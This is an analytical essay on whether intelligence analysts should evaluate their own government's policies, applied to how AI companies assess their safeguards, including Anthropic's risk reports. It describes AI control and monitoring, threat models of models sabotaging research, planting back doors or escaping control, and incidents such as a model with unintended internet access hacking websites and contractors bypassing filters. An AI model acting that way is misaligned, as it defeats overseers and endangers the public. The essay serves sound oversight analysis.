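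Robert Gates, who led the CIA's analysts from 1982 to 1986, tried to reverse this practice. He remarked that the analysts knew how every government in the world worked except their own, and he wanted every assessment to spell out what its main judgements meant for US policy. Davis was then teaching a course for experienced analysts, who regularly cited Kent as a reason to resist. By 1991 Davis saw substantial change. Analysts were writing more often for particular officials, though they still seldom pointed out which parts of a foreign situation the United States could influence.

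Davis allows much more room for evaluation in a later memorandum, *Tensions in Analyst-Policymaker Relations*. He considers it professional for analysts to weigh the costs and benefits of policy options, provided policymakers make the choice and answer for it. He objects to politicised analysis, in which an analyst distorts facts or judgements to support or oppose a policy, or handles evidence so badly that the result is just as distorted.

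Policymakers do not always accept this distinction. One senior official complained to CIA analysts that every assessment that found a flaw in an administration initiative was "analytic policymaking", because it gave Congress a reason to refuse funding. By that standard, analysts interfere in policy even when they accurately report that a policy is failing.

Analysts have sometimes judged their own side's policies anyway. In the 1960s, officials asked them to reconsider how well the strategic hamlet programme was working, in which the South Vietnamese government, with American support, moved villagers into fortified settlements to cut them off from communist guerrillas. Analysts had evidently already judged whether the programme was succeeding, since officials disputed their view. The border chapter of the 2026 Annual Threat Assessment is a more recent example.

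Officials also complain that analysts underrate what American "carrots and sticks" can achieve. The complaint has some merit even when an analyst has properly avoided evaluating policy. An analyst who writes that a foreign government is unlikely to back down has already made a judgment about how well American pressure works, and that judgment is harder to check if it is left unstated.

### The argument, premise by premise

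Kent did not set out his reasoning as a formal argument, but one can reconstruct it in four steps:

1. Judging a policy gives the analyst a stake in it.
2. A stake biases the threat estimate.
3. Someone else evaluates the policy.
4. Analysts should therefore leave the policy out of their estimates.

Kent comes close to making the first two claims himself. The claim that someone else evaluates the policy is an inference about what his position needs, because otherwise the boundary would leave nobody to notice a failing policy. He wrote only that people with expert knowledge of American politics would make the policy, not that anyone would check it.

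Judging a policy does not necessarily create a stake in it. GAO's auditors judge federal programmes for a living, and they are not usually thought to be committed to a programme's success or failure as a result. Kent himself was willing to let analysts compare courses of action as long as they did not pick one.

The best reply is that GAO's auditors, unlike intelligence analysts, do not also estimate the threat. Suppose an analyst reports that sanctions on a hostile state are failing. If that state later becomes less dangerous, the earlier report will look wrong, so the analyst has a reason to read new evidence as alarming. Readers may suspect this bias even when it is absent, as the complaint about "analytic policymaking" suggests. This is a good reason to have different people estimate threats and evaluate policies, or at least to keep analysts from campaigning for a policy, but a weaker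 reason to keep them from ever describing a policy's effects.

Kent gives the most convincing account of how a stake in the conclusion could bias an estimate. An analyst reasoning from the facts towards a conclusion takes what Kent calls a "clandestine peep ahead" and sees that it may embarrass someone senior, hurt the agency's budget or help a policy the analyst opposes. The analyst then reworks the argument, giving some facts more weight and forgetting others, until it reaches a safer conclusion. Kent hoped that intelligence professionals did this less often than policy officials.

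Harold Ford, a veteran of Kent's office, writes in the same collection that a director of central intelligence objected to an estimate because Kent's staff had not consulted the policy officials who "really knew" the situation. The director ordered the staff to see those officials and rewrite the estimate, but later told Kent that the original had been right.

This evidence has limits. Kent had a stake in describing the armed services' analysts as biased, because the office he ran competed with them. He also acknowledged that officers sincerely believed the country needed the forces they were defending. More importantly, the Air Force and the Army owned the bombers and divisions whose budgets were at risk. Their behaviour is evidence against letting the owners of a response estimate the threat, but it is much weaker evidence about independent analysts who assess someone else's response.

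Analysts who stay out of policy still face political pressure. Before Kent arrived, the CIA's analysts had angered the defence establishment by reporting the limits of Soviet military power, which undercut the case for a large peacetime military. Donald Steury, who edited Kent's essays, writes that by the late 1960s critics mainly called the Office of National Estimates irrelevant, though its position on Vietnam also conflicted with the administration's. The CIA's director dissolved the office in 1973, after which charges of political bias replaced those of irrelevance.

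Detached analysts can also miss something because they have looked too little at their own side. In September 1962 Kent's office argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and on 14 October an American spy plane photographed them there. Kent said that Soviet leaders had misread American intentions and made a mistake no analyst could have predicted. Even on his account, the right answer depended partly on how Soviet leaders saw American policy, which is the kind of link between American policy and foreign decisions that Kendall wanted analysts to study.

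Even so, one source of bias seems better than two, which is a reason to leave policy out of estimates. Publishing disagreements can also protect against bias. In Kent's system, the director of central intelligence was responsible for each estimate. The heads of the other agencies could not outvote him, but they could publish their disagreement in a footnote. Readers could then see that the Air Force wanted a higher number and discount it.

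**Does someone else evaluate the policy?** The Pentagon has an independent office to oversee tests of whether new weapons work in realistic conditions. It is a useful test case because its role is so clear on paper. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that reorganisation and large staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) says that the Pentagon stopped issuing these reports in August 2026. The Pentagon said that its cuts to the office would save money, while critics warned of costly mistakes.

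One can reply that an evaluation can be useful without being public, and that GAO's report is itself a sign that someone is checking. If an evaluator is too weak, the natural remedy is to strengthen it, not to give its work to the CIA. But then the case for leaving a policy out of estimates depends on how well others evaluate it, and an analyst can't assume that they do so just because an organisation chart lists an evaluator.

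### Net assessment

Defence officials have long used net assessments to weigh both sides without asking intelligence analysts to do it alone. A threat estimate might count an enemy's bombers. A net assessment also estimates how many would get past the defences, how much damage those would do, and what would be left to strike back with. This requires information about the analyst's own side that is at least as sensitive as anything spies collect about the other.

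The first difficulty was getting information about American plans. In 1952 the director of central intelligence, Walter Bedell Smith, wanted a combined study of how badly a Soviet attack could hurt the United States, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were reluctant to share their war plans with an outside agency. In the mid-1950s the National Security Council eventually set up a Net Evaluation Subcommittee, which the chairman of the Joint Chiefs led and the director of central intelligence joined as a member. The military could then supply the American half of the study and keep control of it, while the intelligence agencies supplied the Soviet half.

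The subcommittee's small staff worked through imaginary nuclear wars and briefed the president on the results. After one briefing in January 1956, Eisenhower wrote in his diary that if an attack came with almost no warning, about 65% of Americans would need medical care and most of those would have no chance of getting it. The Soviet Union would suffer roughly three times as much damage. These estimates allowed for American defences, so they were estimates of residual risk.

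The subcommittee lasted about a decade. President Johnson abolished it in 1965, after Defense Secretary Robert McNamara argued that newer studies by the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs had made its work marginal. That left more of the evaluation to the Defense Department, which controlled the forces.

The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment took up the method in 1973. The Department of Defense (2026) describes the director's task as comparing the "standing, trends, and future prospects" of American military capabilities with those of other countries. Andrew Marshall, director from 1973 until January 2015, wanted the office to diagnose problems and leave the prescriptions to others, which is close to the analysis Kent had allowed in 1949. Because the director advised the defense secretary directly, he was better placed than a CIA analyst to ask for data on American forces.

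The office was small, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of roughly $20 million, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington defence think tank. CNAS credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades early and with analysis that often went against received opinion. Outsiders can't easily check such claims because much of the work is secret. The New York Times (2025) quotes the political scientist Eliot Cohen, who wrote that some of the office's studies went to only one or two readers. The newspaper adds that the office took on risky research that others in the Pentagon avoided, which sometimes produced no tangible or immediate results.

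That made the office hard to defend when money was short, and it narrowly survived budget cuts in 2013. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its closure. His memo reassigned all the staff and cancelled related contracts, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth 'disestablishing' Office of Net Assessment, Pentagon's strategic analysis specialists* (2025). Bertuca (2025) reported the same day, in *Hegseth to restructure Office of Net Assessment*, that the Pentagon's spokesman said the department would rebuild the office "in alignment with the department's strategic priorities". In Singapore, Yang (2025) warned in *Lights Out at the Office of Net Assessment* that the closure would weaken American analysis of Chinese strategy and make miscalculation more likely.

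Hegseth restored the office in October 2025 with a lower rank and a smaller budget. The Department of Defense list, updated in August 2026, still records both the office and the director's post as disestablished and doesn't mention the restoration. Their section of the list also covers posts that have lost their former rank, so the entry may be incomplete. The office's history suggests that an evaluator can get good access to its own side's data by working for the person in charge, but that person can close the evaluator's office with a memo. The promise to align the office with the department's priorities is also awkward, because CNAS valued it for disagreeing with them.

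Net assessment challenges Kent's argument less than it first appears to, because the intelligence agencies still estimate the foreign threat and a separate body combines their work with information about American forces. That body is the evaluator his argument needs but lacks. But net assessment does show that governments can weigh their own plans against a threat, and have done so on matters as secret as nuclear war.

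### Whether the argument carries over to AI

Kent, Kendall and Davis wrote about foreign governments, so applying their reasoning to AI is an inference. For some AI threats, the usual reasons for staying out of policy apply about as strongly as they do for foreign governments. An analyst can study how the Chinese military uses AI without judging an American company's filters, just as an analyst in the 1950s could study Soviet bombers without judging American air defences.

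The reasons for leaving policy out of estimates apply less well when the hazard comes from American models. Kent divided the work between analysts and policymakers on the assumption that the threat was abroad and the response was at home. If a criminal gang uses an American company's model to break into hospitals, the company has built both the tool and the safeguards that are supposed to stop the gang. An analyst can't say how dangerous the gang is without some idea of how well the safeguards work.

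Suppose a model with no safeguards would lead to 100 serious attacks a year. If its safeguards stop 90% of them, 10 remain, but if they stop only half, 50 remain. Analysts who aren't allowed to judge the safeguards have no basis for choosing between 10 and 50. If they report only the inherent risk of 100 attacks, a minister could easily mistake it for a forecast.

Analysts could get round this by using Kendall's contingent predictions, publishing all three numbers and saying what each assumes. They would still be following Kent's rule, because they would not have to approve or condemn anyone's safeguards, and readers would learn how much depends on those safeguards. Someone would still have to find out whether the real figure is closer to 90% or to 50%.

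The worry that analysts have a stake in what they assess may be more serious for AI than it was for Soviet bombers. The National Security Agency is an intelligence agency, but it also helps run the government's voluntary review of new models, because its director decides which ones the review covers. If its analysts also judged whether the review is working, they would be in a position similar to that of the Air Force officers who estimated Soviet bombers while their service was asking for B-52s. This is a reason to have someone else evaluate the review, and Kent would probably have agreed.

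It is much less clear who would evaluate the plan for keeping AI safe. In defence, one department holds the war plans, and the president can order it to share them. The AI plan is spread across several companies and agencies, and neither Executive Order 14409 nor GAO's audit covers whether it is good enough. Kent assumed without argument that someone else was evaluating the policy, and that assumption is therefore weakest for AI.

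Intelligence analysts aren't necessarily the right people to fill this gap. They may lack the technical skill, and private companies own much of the evidence about safeguards. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee got its American data because the officer who led it also led the Joint Chiefs. A net assessment office for AI would need a comparable way to get test results and security records from the companies, which take part in the government's current review voluntarily.

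## What AI companies publish about whether their safeguards and plans work

Private companies hold most of the evidence about AI safeguards, so their publications are the most likely place to find evaluations of those safeguards. Several companies publish test results, and Anthropic regularly rates the risk that remains after its mitigations. But two broad surveys found that no leading company had published an estimate of the chance that its plan for controlling advanced AI will succeed.

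### No numbers from nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies in a regular index. For the 2025 edition, its staff looked for strategies to align or control advanced AI that included the company's own estimate of the chance of success. (Aligning an AI means getting it to pursue the goals its developers intend, and controlling it means preventing harm even if alignment fails.) The staff found no such estimate from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI, xAI or Zhipu AI.

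The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers nine companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), Alibaba Cloud and Mistral. One column is for "quantitative bounds on control/alignment failure risk". A hypothetical example is a company stating that its monitoring would miss fewer than one sabotage attempt in a thousand. The entry for all nine companies is "No public-facing quantitative safety plan found."

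The companies differ more in what they have written about their strategies for ensuring control or alignment. The institute's staff found no explicit strategy at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, though all three regularly update their research and planning. Meta had started to engage with the subject, and xAI had made early efforts but showed no sign of following up. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral had published no strategy. Z.ai told the institute that it has an internal strategy but has not made it public.

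The index can't detect an estimate that a company keeps to itself, as Z.ai's answer illustrates. The staff relied on public documents available by 3 June 2026 and on a 35-question survey, which five of the nine companies answered. They assume official reports are truthful because they cannot check them, and acknowledge that it is hard to tell a poor strategy from poor disclosure.

The institute also has its own views about AI. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Its panel of seven outside experts gave no company more than a D+ for preparing for extreme risks, but other experts might be more generous. The finding about numbers depends less on opinion, because a company could refute it by pointing to a published figure.

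However, the column leaves out misuse, so a well-tested filter against biological weapons would not count. It also leaves out any result without a number, even a clear verdict in words.

Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman came close to estimating a plan's success in a 2025 post, which the Future of Life Institute quotes. "Putting up Bumpers" proposes many largely independent lines of defence against misaligned AI. Bowman wrote that this work "can almost entirely mitigate the risk" of unwittingly giving misaligned agents of about human-expert ability a chance to cause severe harm. But Bowman conceded that the approach mostly means giving up on highly confident, principled arguments for safety.

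### What twelve safety frameworks promise

A company could use its safety framework to commit to testing its mitigations and stating how well they must work. To find out how far companies do this, researchers at SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, scored twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it did not mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

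Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting commitments their competitors have already made.

The mitigation scores below cover how precisely a company defines its measures and whether it commits to testing and monitoring them. The internal audit scores cover checks by an independent function inside the company.

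| Company | Mitigation | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 41% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 38% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 50% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 10% |
| G42 | 24% | 25% |
| Amazon | 23% | 0% |
| Meta | 20% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 0% |
| Cohere | 12% | 0% |
| Magic | 8% | 0% |
| Naver | 8% | 0% |
| xAI | 5% | 10% |

One criterion comes close to measuring whether mitigations work. It requires proof that a company's safeguards against misuse meet the company's own standard, and no framework scored above 25% on it. Part of the problem is that the standards are vague. None of the twelve companies set a measurable target, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which an AI acts against its developers' wishes and they can't stop it, was 6%.

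The scores for internal audit are low partly because companies leave its scope unclear. Microsoft got the highest score for stating that its framework is subject to independent internal audit, but it didn't specify whether the auditors assess the risks themselves or only check whether staff follow procedure. In its policy at the time, Anthropic promised a review by an outside party about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the company had tested a filter on schedule without checking whether the filter worked.

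Companies also often promise to develop mitigations without specifying them. Anthropic wrote about developing plans to audit and assess its security programme, and Google DeepMind wrote about "iterative and flexible tailoring of mitigations". The researchers accept that this flexibility may be sensible when nobody knows what will work. But outsiders can't evaluate a measure the company hasn't chosen yet, and by the time it chooses one, the dangerous model may already exist. Companies are more specific about protecting their models from theft, where they can borrow from ordinary cybersecurity. Amazon's framework describes the company's security measures over nearly three pages and names the encryption standards the company uses.

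These scores measure what companies promise, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. The researchers deliberately left out system cards and other publications, and they scored Anthropic's policy from May 2025, before the company began publishing Risk Reports. The scores are therefore good evidence that companies seldom commit to evaluating their mitigations, but weaker evidence that they seldom evaluate them. SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework.

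### Do the frameworks imply too much confidence?

MIRI's complaint that no framework states an acceptable level of residual risk fits these results. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. xAI came closer than most by setting a threshold of more than a hundred deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. By OpenAI's definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Both companies specify how bad an outcome would have to be, but not what chance of it they would tolerate. OpenAI's definition, for example, doesn't distinguish a one-in-ten chance of killing thousands of people from a one-in-a-million chance.

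MIRI's broader criticism is that the frameworks imply unreasonable confidence. One interpretation is that a company that keeps building until a test detects a dangerous capability assumes that it has thought of the danger, that the test will detect it, and that a mitigation will be ready in time. If the company has little evidence for these assumptions, continuing to build implies more confidence than the evidence justifies. SaferAI's scores support this argument for the first assumption. Nine of the twelve frameworks scored zero on looking for previously unknown risks, and the other three scored no more than 10%.

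The best reply is that a company that gives no probability may be uncertain rather than confident. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate one, and an invented figure of 0.1% would look more reliable than it was. On this view, a framework lets a company act under uncertainty by taking a step, testing the result and revising its rules. SaferAI's researchers partly agree, and suggest that current frameworks may be better suited to helping companies improve their own practice than to letting outsiders hold them to account.

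This reply is a good reason not to demand a precise probability, but it doesn't fully answer MIRI. A company that releases a model has decided that the risk is acceptable, whether or not it has put a number on that risk. It could still describe the evidence that would have changed its decision.

### Results from before and after mitigation

Companies can also provide evidence by publishing how a model behaves with and without its safeguards. In July 2025, FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* compared what developers had published about seven AI systems. Only OpenAI had reported both kinds of result, for its o1 model, and it had not yet done so for o3. Anthropic had tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that refused fewer requests, but it had not published results with the safeguards in place. Google had published results for Gemini 1.5 with its safeguards but not without them.

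The developers of open models had published less. Alibaba gave only basic results with mitigations in place, and DeepSeek reported no safety evaluation of R1. Meta wrote that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" in what malicious users could do with Llama 3.1, but did not give the results behind this statement.

FAR.AI then ran a small experiment to show why both results matter. Its researchers had no access to models without safeguards, so they estimated each model's knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. They turned the questions into requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

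| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests it complied with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous when compared only on knowledge. A comparison of refusals alone makes o1 look about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although o1 knows much more and would be more useful to an attacker who got past its safeguards. The researchers describe the exercise as a proof of concept, and all four models are now old.

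Reporting has also improved since then, at least at Anthropic. Its February report includes both a trial of what people could do with the safeguards removed and evidence from hackers who attacked the classifiers. But the two measured different things, so readers still can't subtract one result from the other to see how much the safeguards reduce risk.

### Google DeepMind's roadmap

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* is by far the longest of the plans in the 2025 index, at about 80,000 words by the Future of Life Institute's estimate. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI roughly as capable as the top 1% of skilled adults, and describes its arrival before 2030 as plausible. It concentrates on misuse by people and on misalignment, and leaves plans for superintelligence to other work.

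The plan has two lines of defence against misalignment. The first is to train the model well, partly by using AI to help people judge answers that are too complex for them to check alone. The second, in case this training fails, is to treat the model as an untrusted insider, limit its access and have other AI systems watch for harmful actions. For misuse, the company would test the model for dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and then have a red team attack them. It would use the results to argue, in a safety case, either that the model cannot cause the harm or that the safeguards would prevent it.

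The paper matches measures to dangers in unusual depth, explaining why each measure should help with a particular danger and what should happen if it fails. It doesn't estimate how likely the two lines of defence are to hold. It says that "this is a roadmap rather than a solution" and lists numerical measures for safety cases among the problems researchers have yet to solve.

That admission is a judgement that the plan is not yet enough. Google DeepMind's safety team had similarly written in 2024 that its main lines of research "do not necessarily add up to a systematic way of addressing risk". It explained that even perfect oversight during training would not be enough if the model later encountered situations unlike those it had trained on.

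An unfinished plan is reasonable if the company will wait until the plan is ready. The first version of Google DeepMind's safety framework mentioned putting development or deployment on hold, according to the Future of Life Institute. The second version weakened this to a step the company might take, and the latest, from April 2026, has no such commitment. Readers therefore know the roadmap has gaps, but not what the company will do if it builds AGI before filling them.

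### Anthropic's February report

Anthropic's Risk Reports are the strongest example of a company evaluating its own mitigations. The February report covers four dangers: sabotage by Anthropic's models, the rapid automation of research, known chemical and biological weapons, and novel ones. For each, it describes the threat, the models' capabilities and the company's mitigations, and then rates the overall risk.

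The sabotage section covers the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation tampers with the organisation's systems or decisions, for example by altering the results of safety research, and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. The company first argues that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, has no consistent dangerous goals and isn't good enough at deception to have fooled the tests behind this conclusion. It then describes its monitoring and security controls and their limitations. Finally, it works through eight ways the harm could happen, such as a model hiding back doors in code or escaping to run outside the company's control. It rates the whole risk "very low but not negligible".

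The balance between threat and mitigation varies by danger. On sabotage, Anthropic spends about seventeen pages on the model's abilities and behaviour and four on mitigations, with a few more in an appendix. On known kinds of weapon, it spends about two pages on what the models can do and four on mitigations. Page counts are a crude measure, but the difference makes sense. If Opus 4.6 is unlikely to attempt sabotage, monitoring does not have to catch much. Anthropic can't assume that nobody will try to use its models to build a weapon, so its case there depends more on filters.

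For each danger, the company considers both how much risk it adds to the risk other developers already pose and how much risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. Both are useful, since a company could add very little risk only because its competitors are careless.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) followed in April and covered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. The company divided the danger into the risk that the model attempts something harmful and the risk that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. Estimating the second risk requires evaluating the mitigations, and the company used evidence of their effectiveness and coverage.

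Before training a model, Anthropic checks the training tasks for flaws that would reward cheating. In the April document, it reported that the check caught numerous problems but missed some, and that it had "not quantified the effectiveness" of the process. It also reported errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security. It did not consider these errors a significant danger at this level of capability, but called them unacceptable for more capable models. It rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models".

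### The August report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and covers events up to 15 July. For misalignment, which replaces sabotage as the name of the first danger, the company sets out its reasoning more formally than before. As Zvi summarises it, the risk from each kind of misalignment is the product of three terms:

risk = chance that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that mitigations fail to prevent

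The last term is an evaluation of the company's own mitigations. Suppose a kind of misalignment has a 1% chance of occurring and would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 1 unit if mitigations prevent 90% of the harm, and 5 units if they prevent half.

Anthropic's argument is mostly qualitative. The company judges that catastrophic harm is "likely to be mitigated" if it already knows about the misalignment, or if the misalignment is unknown but appears only in particular situations. It considers mitigation only "somewhat likely" if the misalignment is unknown and appears across a broad range of situations.

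Zvi disagrees with the last judgement because he thinks a company that has failed to notice such a widespread problem is unlikely to have mitigated it. He also doubts that Anthropic's monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. In one set of evaluations, a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its old records. His objection is serious because Anthropic's case depends heavily on noticing a misaligned model before it does great harm.

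Ratings rose for at least two of the four dangers and apparently for a third.

| Danger | February 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage or misalignment | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Automated research | Very low | Low, with less confidence |
| Known kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Low |
| Novel kinds of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | Not raised |

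Anthropic's risk rating for automated research is uncertain. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on the report's cybersecurity implications, says the rating stayed at "low", but Anthropic's own February summary says "very low". The post adds that the company's best tests of research tasks have saturated, meaning that models do so well on them that the tests no longer register improvement. Anthropic also reported that AI was making its internal research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), an outside assessment, had already criticized the February rating for lacking adequate support.

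Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", and that it had chosen "low" to reflect uncertainty. This is reasonable, since a long argument can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed even when each step looks sound.

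Readers know a little about how the company reached this decision because Anthropic had one of its models, Mythos 5, compare a draft with internal messages, documents and code, and published the model's review. The review described the decision as "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. It found the draft largely faithful, but called one section "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an especially informative incident in full. Anthropic accepted the criticisms as fair, but wrote that it had lacked time to address some of them in more detail. A company's own model is hardly an independent reviewer, as the review noted, but this one had access to internal records that most outsiders never see.

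The rating for novel weapons did not rise, but Anthropic changed the threshold in its policy. The threshold went from AI that could "significantly help" people trying to build such weapons to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company concedes that its models may significantly help these people, but concludes that the models do not meet the new threshold. The new wording may describe the danger better, but it makes the two reports harder to compare. Zvi worries that it also draws attention away from other ways AI could help someone build a novel weapon.

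### Eleven months without the filters

The most consequential correction in the August report concerns the danger from known kinds of biological weapon. It follows from an eleven-month period when Anthropic's classifiers did not run on its contractor platforms. When Anthropic rated this danger "very low but not negligible" in February, the classifiers had been missing from those platforms for about nine months.

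The stray setting had turned off logging as well as blocking, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms", according to The Next Web. Staff could find suspicious conversations only by going back to the raw transcripts.

The people with access were contractors vetted by outside vendors, not Anthropic employees. Anthropic conceded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the individuals and small groups that its filters against known weapons are meant to stop. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models instead of just rating a fixed set of answers, so someone looking for help with a weapon would have had many chances to ask for it.

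Anthropic later searched the conversations with Claude Sonnet 5 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Staff read the 62 flagged transcripts that did not come from its own teams or from attack exercises, plus a random 30 from the exercises. They did find a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

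This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on how well one of Anthropic's models detects dangerous biology. As far as the published account shows, staff read only transcripts that the model flagged, so they may have missed some cases.

Anthropic still raised February's rating to "low", because there might be other gaps like this one. It wrote that February's report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The company had evidence that the classifiers were effective where they ran, but it was wrong about where they ran. That error justifies a higher rating even if the contractors did no harm, because it gave Anthropic more reason to doubt the coverage of its other safeguards.

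The August report discloses a second failure on the same platforms. After an outside tip in April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and reported that nobody had stolen model weights or reached customer data.

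The disclosures are a reason to publish risk assessments regularly, since a company that publishes only when it releases a model has no obvious occasion to correct an old rating. They are also a reason to be cautious about the ratings of companies that have disclosed nothing comparable. Those companies may have had no such gaps in their filters, or they may not have looked for them.

### What "low" and "very low" mean

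Anthropic attaches no probability to either term in the summary of its February report, so readers can't tell how likely a "very low" risk is. It does partly quantify how bad the outcomes would be. In the sabotage section, Anthropic gives priority to events that could cause "a very large increase" in the likelihood of a global catastrophe, and offers a proportional increase of 50% or more as an example.

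The August definition of misalignment risk complicates the labels further because it combines probability with severity into the total harm the company expects after mitigation. A one in 10,000 chance of an event that would kill 10 million people has an expected toll of 1,000 deaths, the same as an event that is certain to kill 1,000 people. Most people would call the first event very unlikely, but they might not call an expected 1,000 deaths a low risk.

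The labels allow a rough ranking, since "low" is worse than "very low", but they don't reliably track changes in the company's assessment. In April the company decided that the risk of misalignment had risen, but it kept the words "very low" and added a qualification. In August it changed the label to "low", although it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". An outsider who saw only the labels would have missed the April increase, and might have wrongly assumed that the August change came from a new calculation.

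Anthropic could make the labels more useful by publishing a rough probability range for each one, or by describing a discovery that would move a rating from "low" to "moderate". The contractor gap is a good example of such a discovery, but the company explained its effect on the rating only afterwards.

### OpenAI, Meta and Google

OpenAI's framework says that its safeguards against misuse should resist jailbreaks, detect harmful use and restrict some access to trusted users. When the company assessed GPT-5, its staff compiled evidence on the safeguards in an internal report, and outside red teams attacked them, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI promises to publish summaries of its tests, its safeguards and its reasons for releasing its most capable models. This process can amount to testing, and the internal group that reviews the evidence is supposed to judge whether the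 safeguards are sufficient.

However, OpenAI has dropped a rule that allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards, its "post-mitigation score", was medium or below. The 2025 version of its framework has only the vaguer "sufficiently minimize" requirement, which gives outsiders less to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* points out that the company's leaders can also make decisions without the review group.

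Meta made a more specific promise in April 2026. It said that for each new frontier model it releases, it will publish a report explaining what risks it assessed, what mitigations it put in place, why they are adequate, and why it accepts the remaining risk in each area. If Meta keeps this promise in full, its reports will contain the same kind of judgement as Anthropic's, although it can redact them to protect trade secrets.

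Google DeepMind has an internal process for assessing how effective its mitigations are, but its framework makes only a limited promise to share the results with outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute, the company may inform governments when a model reaches a critical level of capability and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Google itself judges whether its safeguards leave a risk unmitigated. If it wrongly concludes that they are sufficient, this provision gives it no reason to show a government the evidence.

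## What a company or agency stands to lose by grading its own safety plan

Google DeepMind decides for itself whether its safeguards leave a serious risk, and most other companies and agencies also judge their own plans. According to the incentive explanation, they write little about whether those plans will work because a poor grade could delay a product, give evidence to people who sue, or help a competitor that has not graded itself. A related explanation is that if separate teams test a model, build its safeguards and approve its release, each may leave it to the others to assess the whole plan, even if no one is holding anything back.

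A company that fears delay might never ask whether its safety plan is good enough, while one that fears lawsuits might ask but avoid writing down the answer.

### The price of a poor grade

Under a safety framework, a company may have to add expensive safeguards if it rates a model as high-risk. When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's framework, Fortune (2026) reported. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had failed to keep its safety commitments. OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, which it said this model lacked. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried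 to clarify it in the safety report released with the model.

OpenAI's reading may be correct, but a company that interprets an ambiguous rule just as it wants to release a product has an obvious reason to prefer the less demanding interpretation. The dispute also has legal consequences, because SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires major AI companies to publish their frameworks and follow them.

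OpenAI gave itself an alarming rating for capability and disputed only what the rating required it to do. A "high" cyber rating has some commercial value, because customers can also infer from it that the model is very good at coding, but a finding that the safeguards are inadequate has none. This could be one reason companies write more freely about what their models can do than about weaknesses in their own response.

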